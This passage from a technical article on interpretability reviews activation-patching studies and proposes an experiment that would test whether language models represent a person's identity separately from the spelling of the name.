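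Back-patching corrected between 32% (Llama 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B) of the wrong answers when applied at the end of the description, and 36% to 62% when applied at the end of the prompt.

Those figures count a question as corrected if any pairing of a later source layer with an earlier target layer gave the right answer. A model with 40 layers has 780 such pairs. If each pair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer by accident, and the pairs were independent, at least one would succeed for 54% of questions. Neighbouring pairs behave alike, so the actual share would be lower. The successes also clustered in particular regions of the network, which chance would not explain. But the experiment did not test patching in unrelated states for comparison, or choose a pair on some questions and test it on others. The 66% is therefore an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve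 with a perfect choice of layers for each question. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions.

A genuine success shows that earlier layers can still use the late state. If the state represented Lennon in a form that only the last layers could use, feeding it to layer 5 should not help. But at the end of the description, most of the successful states came from fairly low layers. The model may have needed the extra layers to finish identifying the performer, in which case the saved state was only partly processed. At the end of the prompt, the successful states came from upper layers, where they could contain the request or even the answer as well as the person.

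A successful patch also doesn't show whether the late state represents Lennon himself or only his name. Early layers normally use names to retrieve facts, so patching in a late state that encoded only the words "John Lennon" could work just as well.

Earlier and later layers don't necessarily represent an entity in the same way. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities, each named by a single token. In an eight-layer model, they compared the state for an unnamed entity after layer 5 with the state after layer 1 when the prompt named the same entity. The cosine similarity was about zero (−0.003), where 1 would mean the same direction. They then trained a model that passes its states through the same four layers twice, and the similarity rose to 0.81. They also tested both models on two-hop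 questions, which require combining two facts. The eight-layer model failed almost all questions whose second fact had appeared in training only on its own, never as the second step of a two-hop question. The looped model answered 97% of these correctly if the first fact had appeared in two-hop questions during training, and 84% if it had not.

### Two descriptions of one entity

If the identity account is right, different descriptions of one person should lead to interchangeable states. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their small models by replacing the state for the unnamed entity in a two-hop question with one from a different description of the same entity. With real people, this would be like replacing the state for "the singer of 'Superstition'" with the state for "the singer of 'Higher Ground'" in the question about the singer's mother.

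The researchers ran two checks to make sure the model was not ignoring the patched state. First, they replaced the state with noise, which ruined the answer. Second, they replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, so that the model couldn't use an answer it had already stored there.

Early in training, the swaps usually failed, so the model was representing the entity differently for each description. They began to succeed at about the same time as the model learned to answer two-hop questions it had not seen. Evidently, training can produce a state shared by several descriptions of the same entity. These results don't show whether large models have such states for people, and they don't cover alternative names or spellings, because each entity had only one name with one spelling.

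### Reaching the answer without the person

A correct answer to a longer question is weaker evidence that the model identified anyone while answering. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a four-hop question was readable at the end of the prompt from layer 4.2 on average, while the first unnamed entity was readable at the last token of the named subject from layer 5.6. If the model had worked through the hops in order, the answer should have become readable last. The reversal remained when the researchers applied filters to remove spurious readings from early layers.

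They suggest that the context makes some answers likely before the model has worked out every step. This guess can influence the output, especially in weaker models and on longer questions. They likewise interpret back-patching as restoring knowledge that the early layers failed to recall. This reversal did not occur in two-hop questions, where the same model reached the unnamed entity at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. So the order that Biran and colleagues found holds for the questions they studied.

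### "Before the Word"

Two-hop studies rarely compare the state a description produces with the state the name produces. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) makes this comparison in three small models, Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. It tests 200 concrete nouns, so the results are about kinds of object rather than individual people.

Each prompt described an object without naming it and ended with "This object is called". The study compared the model's state at "called" with its states for eleven names, the correct one and ten controls of similar length and familiarity. The state for each name was taken at the end of the name in a prompt that contained only "This object is called" and the name. The score was the reciprocal rank of the correct name, which is 1 if its state is the closest, 1/2 if it is the second closest, and so on. Random ranking would average 0.27. A second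 score was the correct name's reciprocal rank when the names were ordered by the probability that the logit lens gave to their first tokens.

The study also copied the single state at "called" into a prompt containing only "this object", and measured how much this raised the probability that the model would write the full name. The gains are in nats, and each nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The baseline is the same patch from either descriptions of other objects or the description of one closely related object.

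| Model and depth | Similarity to the name's state | Logit lens | Gain over other objects | Gain over a closely related object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B, halfway | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, three quarters | 0.68 | 0.52 | 4.58 | 0.70 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, halfway | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, three quarters | 0.82 | 0.39 | 5.73 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3-mini, halfway | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
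| Phi-3-mini, three quarters | 0.90 | 0.62 | 13.11 | 4.28 |

Halfway through the network, the state resembled the name's state somewhat more than chance, but copying it had almost no effect. Copying the states at all the description's tokens had a much larger effect at this depth (7.5 to 16.6 nats over other objects), but that is close to inserting the description itself, and the gain over a closely related object was only 1.3 to 3.9 nats. A Patchscopes-style reading stayed near chance, with a best score of 0.35. It scored only the first token of the name, which may partly explain why it did worse than the readings of full descriptions in larger models.

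For some objects, a model never wrote the name in six attempts but still chose the right description from four. There were 65 such objects for Qwen, 33 for SmolLM2 and 39 for Phi-3. Cárdenas Piepereit matched as many of them as possible with similar objects that the model did name, which gave 15, 30 and 34 pairs. The similarity scores of the two groups did not differ significantly in any model; for Phi-3 they were 0.63 for the objects it failed to name and 0.61 for the others. But copying the description's states raised the probability of the name by 1.5 to 2.5 nats less for the objects the model failed to name. These states still contained information about the name, but it was weaker.

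Another test, which used no names, averaged the states over a description's tokens and checked whether the average was closest to the states for a paraphrase of the same description. For Phi-3, this worked about as well for objects the model couldn't name (0.87) as for those it could (0.83). For SmolLM2, it worked less well for objects the model couldn't name (0.78 against 0.93), but the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero. There were too few pairs to draw a conclusion about Qwen.

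A description and its paraphrase have the same meaning, so if a model's internal states match for both, those states may represent what the description says rather than the person it describes. A test of whether the model represents the person should use descriptions with different content, such as "the author of *Huckleberry Finn*" and "the husband of Olivia Langdon", which both refer to Mark Twain.

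### Names the model is about to write

In most of these experiments, a name researchers recover from a state could be one the model is already preparing to write. The problem is clearest in *Before the Word*, because the name naturally comes next after "This object is called". Copying the single state had a large effect only at the depths where the name was also becoming readable as the next word. The late readings of "John Lennon" at "Imagine" have the same weakness.

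A planned name doesn't count against the identity account, since a model that has identified Lennon should be able to prepare his name. But the name could also be read from a model that has learned that the words "the performer of Imagine" lead to the words "John Lennon", without connecting either phrase to his birthplace or his wife.

Cárdenas Piepereit tried to separate the two by removing two directions from each description's state, one that promotes the first token of the name as output and one that represents the name's tokens as input. The best similarity scores hardly changed (from 0.91 to 0.89 in Phi-3, for example). So predicting the first token doesn't fully explain the similarity between the states, but the model could have stored the rest of a planned name in other directions.

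### Facts without the name, and the name without the facts

A better approach is to ask for something other than the name. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, did this in small models trained on invented facts. They copied the state for an unnamed entity from one two-hop question into another about a different fact. With real people, the source might be "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and the target "The birthplace of the singer of 'Thriller' is". If the model gives Stevie Wonder's birthplace after the patch, it can't have copied the answer from either question, so it must have applied the target's request to the person in the source.

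In the first phase of training, these patches almost never worked, although the logit lens could already read the entity's name from 92% of the states examined for the main group of facts. The patches began to work only later, when the model had learned to answer new two-hop questions. So even when an entity's name can be read from a state, patching in that state may not let the model retrieve facts about the entity.

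Ye and colleagues also found signs of the reverse. For most of the unnamed entities, they removed from training the single facts that would have taught the model to name them directly. The model could name some of them anyway at first, but it lost this ability while it kept improving at two-hop questions about the same entities. It was apparently using states from which it could no longer produce the name, though a trained probe might still have found the name in them.

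The same two results would also be informative about how a large model represents people. To look for facts without the name, an experimenter could take the state at the end of "the author of *Huckleberry Finn*" and remove the directions that promote "Mark", "Twain", "Samuel" and "Clemens". If the model could no longer write either name from that state, the experimenter would copy it into a question about where x died. The answer "Redding, Connecticut" would then be hard to explain by the model planning to write the name. Twain's birthplace would be a worse choice because the novel is set partly in Missouri, and the model might get Missouri from the book. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much damage comes from removing directions at all. Copying the state for "the author of *Moby-Dick*" should lead to New York, where Melville died.

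To test the name without the facts about the author, the experimenter needs a prompt that leads to the same words for another reason. "Mark twain" was also the Mississippi boatmen's call for a depth of two fathoms. A model about to write that call, capitalized so that the tokens match, is planning the author's name without referring to the author. If patching in its state led to Redding as often as patching in the state from the description of the author, the planned words would be enough to explain both results. The patches would have to go into layers where the state for the written name "Mark Twain" also produces Redding, because in later layers a patch could fail even if the state did represent him.

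## A patching experiment that separates identity from spelling

Suppose an experimenter copies the whole hidden state at the end of "Barack Obama" over the state at "x" in the prompt "The wife of x is", and the model answers "Michelle". This doesn't show whether the model represents Obama's identity apart from the spelling of his name, because the copied state includes whatever remains of the spelling, which could have led to the answer by itself. If the state was copied into an early layer, the remaining layers could also have looked Obama up from his name, as in a Patchscope.

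Successes of this kind are common. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, swapped the states of countries, foods, companies, products, landmarks and fruits in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each state came from a prompt that asked for a different kind of fact. In 92.4 to 97.3% of cases, the model gave the same answer as when they changed the written name. They found that these states carry the subject in layers 0 to 14 of 32. The swap would have matched a change of name this closely whether the states represented the things themselves or only their names.

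To separate identity from spelling, an experimenter has to vary the person and the name independently, and measure facts and spelling separately. Researchers have run several parts of this experiment, but the complete design is a proposal.

### Varying the name and the person

The experiment needs several source prompts for each person, which refer to someone in different ways. Mark Twain has no famous namesake, so the last row of the table uses a different person as its example.

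| Source | Example | What changes from the usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Usual name | Mark Twain | Nothing |
| Alias | Samuel Clemens | The whole name, but not the person |
| Misspelling | Mark Twian | Two letters, and possibly several tokens |
| Other script | Марк Твен | Every token, but little of the sound |
| Description | the author of *Huckleberry Finn* | There is no name |
| Similar spelling, other person | Shania Twain | The person, but not the surname |
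| Similar person, other name | Bret Harte | The person, but not the profession, country or century |
| Namesake | the computer scientist Michael Jordan, compared with the basketball player Michael Jordan | The person, but not the name |

The experiment also needs a control name that is spelled like "Samuel Clemens" but refers to someone else, such as the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens. If patching in the state for "Roger Clemens" led the model to name Twain's wife as often as patching in the state for "Samuel Clemens" did, the surname alone would explain the result.

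The source prompt should not ask for the fact that the experimenter will test. In "The wife of Barack Obama", the name comes after "wife", so the state at "Obama" may already contain "Michelle" before the experimenter copies it. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that try to separate attributes within hidden states, includes source sentences that mention an entity without asking about any attribute, such as "Tokyo is a large city". For people, every source prompt could use the same plain sentence, such as "We talked about Mark Twain yesterday", with only the name changed.

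In a test with namesakes, the words that show which person is meant have to come before the name. The closest published experiment is in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026), which patched between prompts that use one word in two senses. One of its example pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The clarifying word comes after "bank", so the model's state at "bank" is identical in both prompts, and copying it from one to the other can't change anything.

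Putting the context first creates a different problem. In "the computer scientist Michael Jordan", the state at "Jordan" may contain "computer scientist" only because the model has just read those words. The experimenter should test facts that can't be guessed from the profession, and compare the result with an invented name, such as "the computer scientist Peter Jordan".

### Reading out facts and spelling

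The target prompts each have an "x" where the copied state goes. For Twain, they could be:

- "x was married to" (Olivia Langdon)
- "x died in the town of" (Redding)
- "x was buried in the city of" (Elmira)
- "x was born in the year" (1835)

The experiment needs to test more than one fact about each person, because the model may have stored only a single association between a name and a word. The facts also have to be independent. Huang and colleagues point out that a city's country determines its continent, so getting both right is little better evidence than getting one right. Before patching, the experimenter should ask each question in plain text under every name to find out which facts the model can recall.

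The experimenter uses another prompt to elicit the name itself. It could give a few examples of copying a word ("cat" to "cat", "hello" to "hello") and then end with "x". The experimenter records how often the model writes "Mark Twain" and how often it writes the name from the source prompt.

Scoring every answer under every question also helps. Each answer should become more likely mainly under its own question. If the patched state also makes "Olivia" more likely after "x died in the town of", the state is promoting words associated with Twain regardless of the question.

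### Varying the source and target layers separately

The experimenter saves the source state after each layer and inserts it at each layer of the target run. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 pairs of layers. Testing every pair with eight sources and five prompts (four for facts and one for spelling) takes 40,960 runs for each person. The experimenter should choose the best pair of layers on half of the people and report the results for the other half, because with so many pairs, some would look good by chance. The back-patching results have this weakness.

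A full sweep can limit how much of the fact lookup happens in the target run. The early Patchscopes readings suggest that states from the first layer or two mostly record the tokens. The experimenter can insert these states at progressively later target layers and note where the model stops producing facts about the person. When the states are inserted at that layer or later, the remaining layers can't retrieve the facts from a record of the tokens.

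Suppose states from source layer 2 work when patched into target layers up to 8, while states from source layer 10 work up to target layer 14. Success at target layers 9 to 14 would then depend on something the model had computed by source layer 10 but not by source layer 2. This would be evidence against the literal-token account, but it would not rule out a late lookup from a fused name. The layer-2 states might also fail partly because their format differs from that of the states later layers normally receive.

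Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, show how much inserting a change early in the network inflates the result. They replaced one entity's name with another in a question, recorded how the hidden states changed, and added this change to the hidden states for a different question about the original entity. At the model's input, this necessarily reproduced 100% of the effect of actually replacing the name, because adding the change there turns one name into the other. Halfway through the network, it reproduced 46 to 70%.

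By halfway through the network, some information about the original entity has already moved to later tokens, so the decline doesn't mean that the states had lost track of the entity. Even the change from the target question itself would not reproduce the full effect if the experimenter added it only at the name's tokens. The effect it would produce there is a better ceiling than 100% for judging a patch in the middle of the network.

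### Why late patches at the end of the prompt only transfer the answer

An experimenter could copy the state at the end of the source prompt instead of the state at the name, but in late layers the end state already contains the answer. Copying it from "Samuel Clemens was married to" into "Florence Nightingale died in" would make the model output "Olivia", which completes the source prompt rather than the target prompt. If both prompts were about marriage, the same output would look like a transfer of identity.

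Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, found this pattern in tasks such as answering a question about a short story. They patched the final position of Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers. Before layer 13, the patch had no effect. At layers 15 and 16, the model applied the source's question to the target's story. For example, if the source's question was about a city, the model might name the city in the target's story. After layer 27, it gave the source's own answer with over 80% of its normal probability. Across 18 models, 98 of 106 model-task combinations showed a similar profile.

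Agarwal also changed the question and the entity together, copying activations from a prompt about Japan's language into one about France's capital. In middle layers, the patched model tended to output "French", which applies the source's question to the target's country. In late layers, it tended to output "Japanese", the source's answer. Transferring identity alone would have produced "Tokyo", but Agarwal did not count that outcome. Late patches from unrelated prompts also often overwrote the output.

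### Controls

Four controls would show whether a result depends on the person rather than on the act of patching.

| Control | What goes into "x" | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-patch | The state that "x" already has | No change |
| Unrelated person | The state for "Florence Nightingale" | Nightingale's facts, and hardly ever Twain's |
| Shuffled source | The state for "Mark Twain", with its numbers in random order | No consistent facts about anyone |
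| Another position | The state at "yesterday" in "We talked about Mark Twain yesterday" | Fewer of Twain's facts than from the name |

The self-patch checks the software, and in Agarwal's experiments it left the answer unchanged at least 99.2% of the time. If patching the state at "yesterday" worked as well as patching the state at the name, the patch would be carrying information about the sentence's topic, which many of its tokens might share.

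*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) shows why the shuffled source matters. The paper studies how Pythia models learn to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model prefers "John". At that stage, replacing the state at the second "John" with the state from a sentence that had "Alice" there moved the preference towards "Mary" by 0.953 logits. A random vector of the same size moved it by 0.920. In the fully trained model, the two replacements lowered the preference for "Mary" by 4.123 and 4.126 logits.

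Nearly all of the effect therefore came from destroying the old state rather than from the contents of the new one. This was possible because anything that weakens "John" counts as a gain for "Mary". Asking for Twain's wife is safer, since a damaged state is unlikely to produce "Olivia". But damage could still make the model give common answers instead, and patching from the shuffled source would show how often that happens.

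### The alias ratio

The raw scores depend on how well the model knows each person and how well patching works at a given pair of layers. A ratio puts the alias on a scale between an unrelated person and the usual name:

alias ratio = (alias − unrelated) / (usual name − unrelated)

Each term is the average probability that the patched model gives to the right answers for Mark Twain. A ratio of 0 means that "Samuel Clemens" does no better than "Florence Nightingale", and 1 means that it does as well as "Mark Twain". All the numbers in this example are invented:

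| Readout | Alias | Unrelated | Usual name | Alias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about Twain | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.52 / 0.59 = 0.88 |
| Writing "Mark Twain" | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.04 / 0.68 = 0.06 |

In this example, the model recalls the facts almost as well from the state for "Samuel Clemens" as from the state for "Mark Twain", but it rarely writes "Mark Twain" from the "Samuel Clemens" state. If it wrote "Samuel Clemens" instead, that state would have preserved the spelling of its own name while leading to the same facts.

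The same formula applies to the other sources. If Bret Harte's state scored 0.30 on Twain's facts, its ratio would be 0.27 / 0.59 = 0.46, and shared attributes could account for about half of the alias's apparent success.

The plain-text scores help in interpreting the ratio. If the model gave the right answers an average probability of only 0.57 when asked about Samuel Clemens in ordinary text, a ratio much above 0.92 would be surprising, and 0.88 would be close to the practical maximum. The ratio is meaningless when the patch barely works for the usual name. Scores of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05, for example, give a ratio of 0.5, but differences that small could be noise. Averaging the scores over many people before dividing is safer than averaging each person's ratio.

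*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) uses a similar measure for models that handle both text and images. The experimenters copied the states for the subject of a short story from a trained version of a model into the untrained version. They then calculated

transferred share = (patched − untrained) / (trained − untrained)

using the margin by which the model preferred the right answer. The share was 38%, 39% and 21% for three trained versions. As the study acknowledges, the swap doesn't isolate which information in the states made the difference. The alias ratio has the same limitation if an experimenter uses it alone, which is why it needs the comparisons with Bret Harte and Roger Clemens.

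### What each account predicts

A high alias ratio on facts can't distinguish the name-unit account from the identity account if the model learned those facts under both names. The experiment therefore needs a fact that appeared in the training data under only one name.

The experimenter could invent such a fact by briefly training the model on sentences saying that Mark Twain owned a boat called the *Harriet Lowe*, always referring to him as "Mark Twain". The next step would be to copy the state for "Samuel Clemens" into the position of "x" in "x owned a boat called". If the model answered "*Harriet Lowe*", the two names would have to be connected somehow. But the training might also lead the model to give that answer for anyone, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test with Bret Harte and Florence Nightingale as controls.

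| Account | Expected result | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Literal-token | States stop giving facts once the target layer is too late for a lookup from the tokens | States still give the facts after that layer |
| Name-unit | An alias gives only facts learned under it; namesakes give the same facts | "Samuel Clemens" gives the boat's name, or each Michael Jordan gives his own birthplace |
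| Identity | The alias gives every fact, including the boat; Bret Harte gives none of those specific to Twain | The alias ratio stays near 0 at every pair of layers, although the model can say that the two names belong to one man |
| Attribute-bundle | The alias and Bret Harte do about equally well | The alias gives "Olivia" and "Redding", but Bret Harte does not |

These results would apply to particular layers, so the literal-token account could be wrong about layer 10 and still be right about layer 2. Failure to carry over the fact about the boat would also be weaker evidence than success, because the brief training might have attached the fact to the words "Mark Twain" even in a model that otherwise represents the man. If the fact did carry over, the model might still have gone from "Clemens" to "Twain" in the target run and then looked up the boat fact. Patching only into late target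 layers would make that less likely.

### Swapping only the identity part

If facts transfer and spelling does not, the state may contain a part for the person and a separate part for the written name. Subspace patching can test this by swapping only some directions of the state. For a single direction *v* of length 1, the patch is

new state = old state + (*v* · source state − *v* · old state) *v*

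The dot product measures how far a state extends along *v*. The patch replaces the old state's value along *v* with the source's and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. For a larger subspace, the experimenter does the same for several mutually perpendicular directions at once.

Suppose the experimenter has found the directions for identity. They could put Florence Nightingale's values for these directions into the state for "Samuel Clemens" and copy the result into "x". The model should then give facts about Nightingale but still write "Samuel Clemens". If they instead swap everything except these directions, the model should give facts about Clemens but write "Florence Nightingale".

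Finding the directions usually requires training. A common method, distributed alignment search, starts from arbitrary directions and adjusts them until swapping them has the desired effect on the output. Here, training would reward swaps that change the facts and penalise swaps that change the spelling. It should use only usual names and some of the facts, leaving new people, aliases and the remaining facts for testing. For example, directions that carry only a person's spouse and birth year would do well on those two questions but fail on the place of death.

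The meaning and spelling lenses provide another set of directions, which did not come from training on names. An experimenter could swap the 256 strongest directions of the meaning lens between two people. Because both lenses cover the whole state to some degree, the experimenter would need to check that the swap leaves the spelling unchanged.

*RAVEL* already tests something similar on people. It includes 928 Nobel laureates, with their award year, birth year, country of birth, field and gender. Huang and colleagues score each attempt to isolate one attribute by

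(share of cases where that attribute changes to the source's value + share of cases where the other attributes stay the same) / 2

A version of distributed alignment search that trains for both goals at once gave the best results on Llama 2 7B. *SAEBench* (2025) later applied the same test to sparse autoencoders, for example by trying to make a model place Paris in Japan while still associating the city with French.

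A test of identity would have the opposite aim, which is to change all of a person's facts together while keeping only the spelling the same. If an experimenter can change a laureate's field without changing the birth year, the state at that layer must contain at least some facts separately. A supposed identity subspace might then be only a collection of such facts. Testing it on facts left out of the training would help check this.

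### The dormant-pathway problem

Training can also find directions that change the answer even though the model doesn't normally use them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number *x* it receives. It has three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and calculates

output = 0 × (first value) + 2 × (second value) + 1 × (third value)

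The first value varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for every input, so the input affects the output only through the third. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two values equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch uses the variation in a disconnected value to activate a pathway that is normally dormant, and it leaves the third value unchanged. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the patch had found where the network stores *x*.

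Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They trained one direction in an MLP block to carry the order of the two names, and another in the residual stream after the same layer. The percentages show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that, on average, the model predicts the wrong name more strongly than the right one.

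| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state of that component | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP block lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly helped the model get the right answer. Replacing the block's weights with random ones produced a direction with an even stronger effect, so the existence of such a direction hardly depended on what the block had learned. In GPT-2 XL, single directions could also change a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, but these effects disappeared under the same checks.

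In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how the network's representations are actually arranged, and that the check for a disconnected part can reject a good direction. When they applied the check to the tiny network's third value, which does carry the signal, the output fell from 5 to 1.8.

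That figure depends on leaving the trimmed direction at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, but so does rescaling the trimmed misleading direction, because both point the same way after trimming. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, though it clearly did in GPT-2 Small.

Their other objections are more useful for designing an experiment on names. The directions for facts came from training on a single pair of facts, so they may only produce one particular answer. The 46.7% reduction also changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases. A drop in the probability of the preferred answer from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% on that measure without changing any answer.

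Both sides would largely agree that the experimenter should patch the residual stream, train the identity directions on many people and test them on others, and count changed answers as well as changes in probability. If patching those directions works but copying the whole state at the same layers does not, a dormant pathway is the more likely explanation.

### The parts that researchers have run

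Chen and colleagues have come closest to the full design, though not with aliases. In one example, they replaced the name of one piece of software, SLIB, with another, JDeveloper, in a question about its developer. This made "Oracle Corporation" (the developer of JDeveloper) more likely relative to "Java" (its programming language). They then tried to reproduce this shift by adding hidden-state changes recorded in questions about the programming language. They measured success by

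share of error removed = 1 − (average error of the reproduced shift) / (average error of predicting no shift)

With changes inserted halfway through the network, the share was 45% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 49% for Llama-3.2-1B. It was 22% for Gemma-2-2B without the special token that normally opens its input. With that token restored, the share was 58 to 69% for the two Gemma models. The controls were random changes and changes produced by replacing a different entity. In Qwen and Llama, blocking later attention to the entity's tokens left 3 to 15% of the benefit from patching them, so most of the benefit depended on attention to the patched name.

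In small models without a chat format, much of the reproduced shift was the same for both questions. The patch made "Oracle Corporation" more likely whether the question asked for the developer or the language. In Llama-3.2-1B, the patch increased the error in the question-specific part of the shift by 11.4%.

Another of their tests gave better evidence that one state can serve several questions. They recorded the change in neutral prompts such as "Tell me about X." and added the same change to both questions. This reduced the question-specific error in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model, and did better than random changes or changes from another entity. Because the added change was the same, any difference between the answers had to come from the questions. This is consistent with a state that represents the entity, but a later lookup from the name would have the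 same effect.

Testing aliases with this experiment would require only different names. The experimenter would record the change from "Florence Nightingale" to "Mark Twain" and the change from "Florence Nightingale" to "Samuel Clemens", and add each to questions about Nightingale. The alias ratio would compare how far each change moved the answers towards Twain's facts. Chen and colleagues' method requires names with the same number of tokens, which would exclude many aliases. It also measures shifts in probability between given answers, but when the models wrote freely, the patch reproduced the answer for the new name in only 5 to 23% of cases.

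Dahiya and Blondin's experiment uses people's names but covers less of the design. They point out that replacing the whole state at the second "John" can't show whether the model was using the name itself or the fact that it was repeated. They therefore replaced only what certain attention heads read at the first "John", and the heads' output followed the substituted name. They call this copying "name identity", but a first name in these sentences has no facts attached to it, so the heads could be copying the token "John" without representing any particular John.
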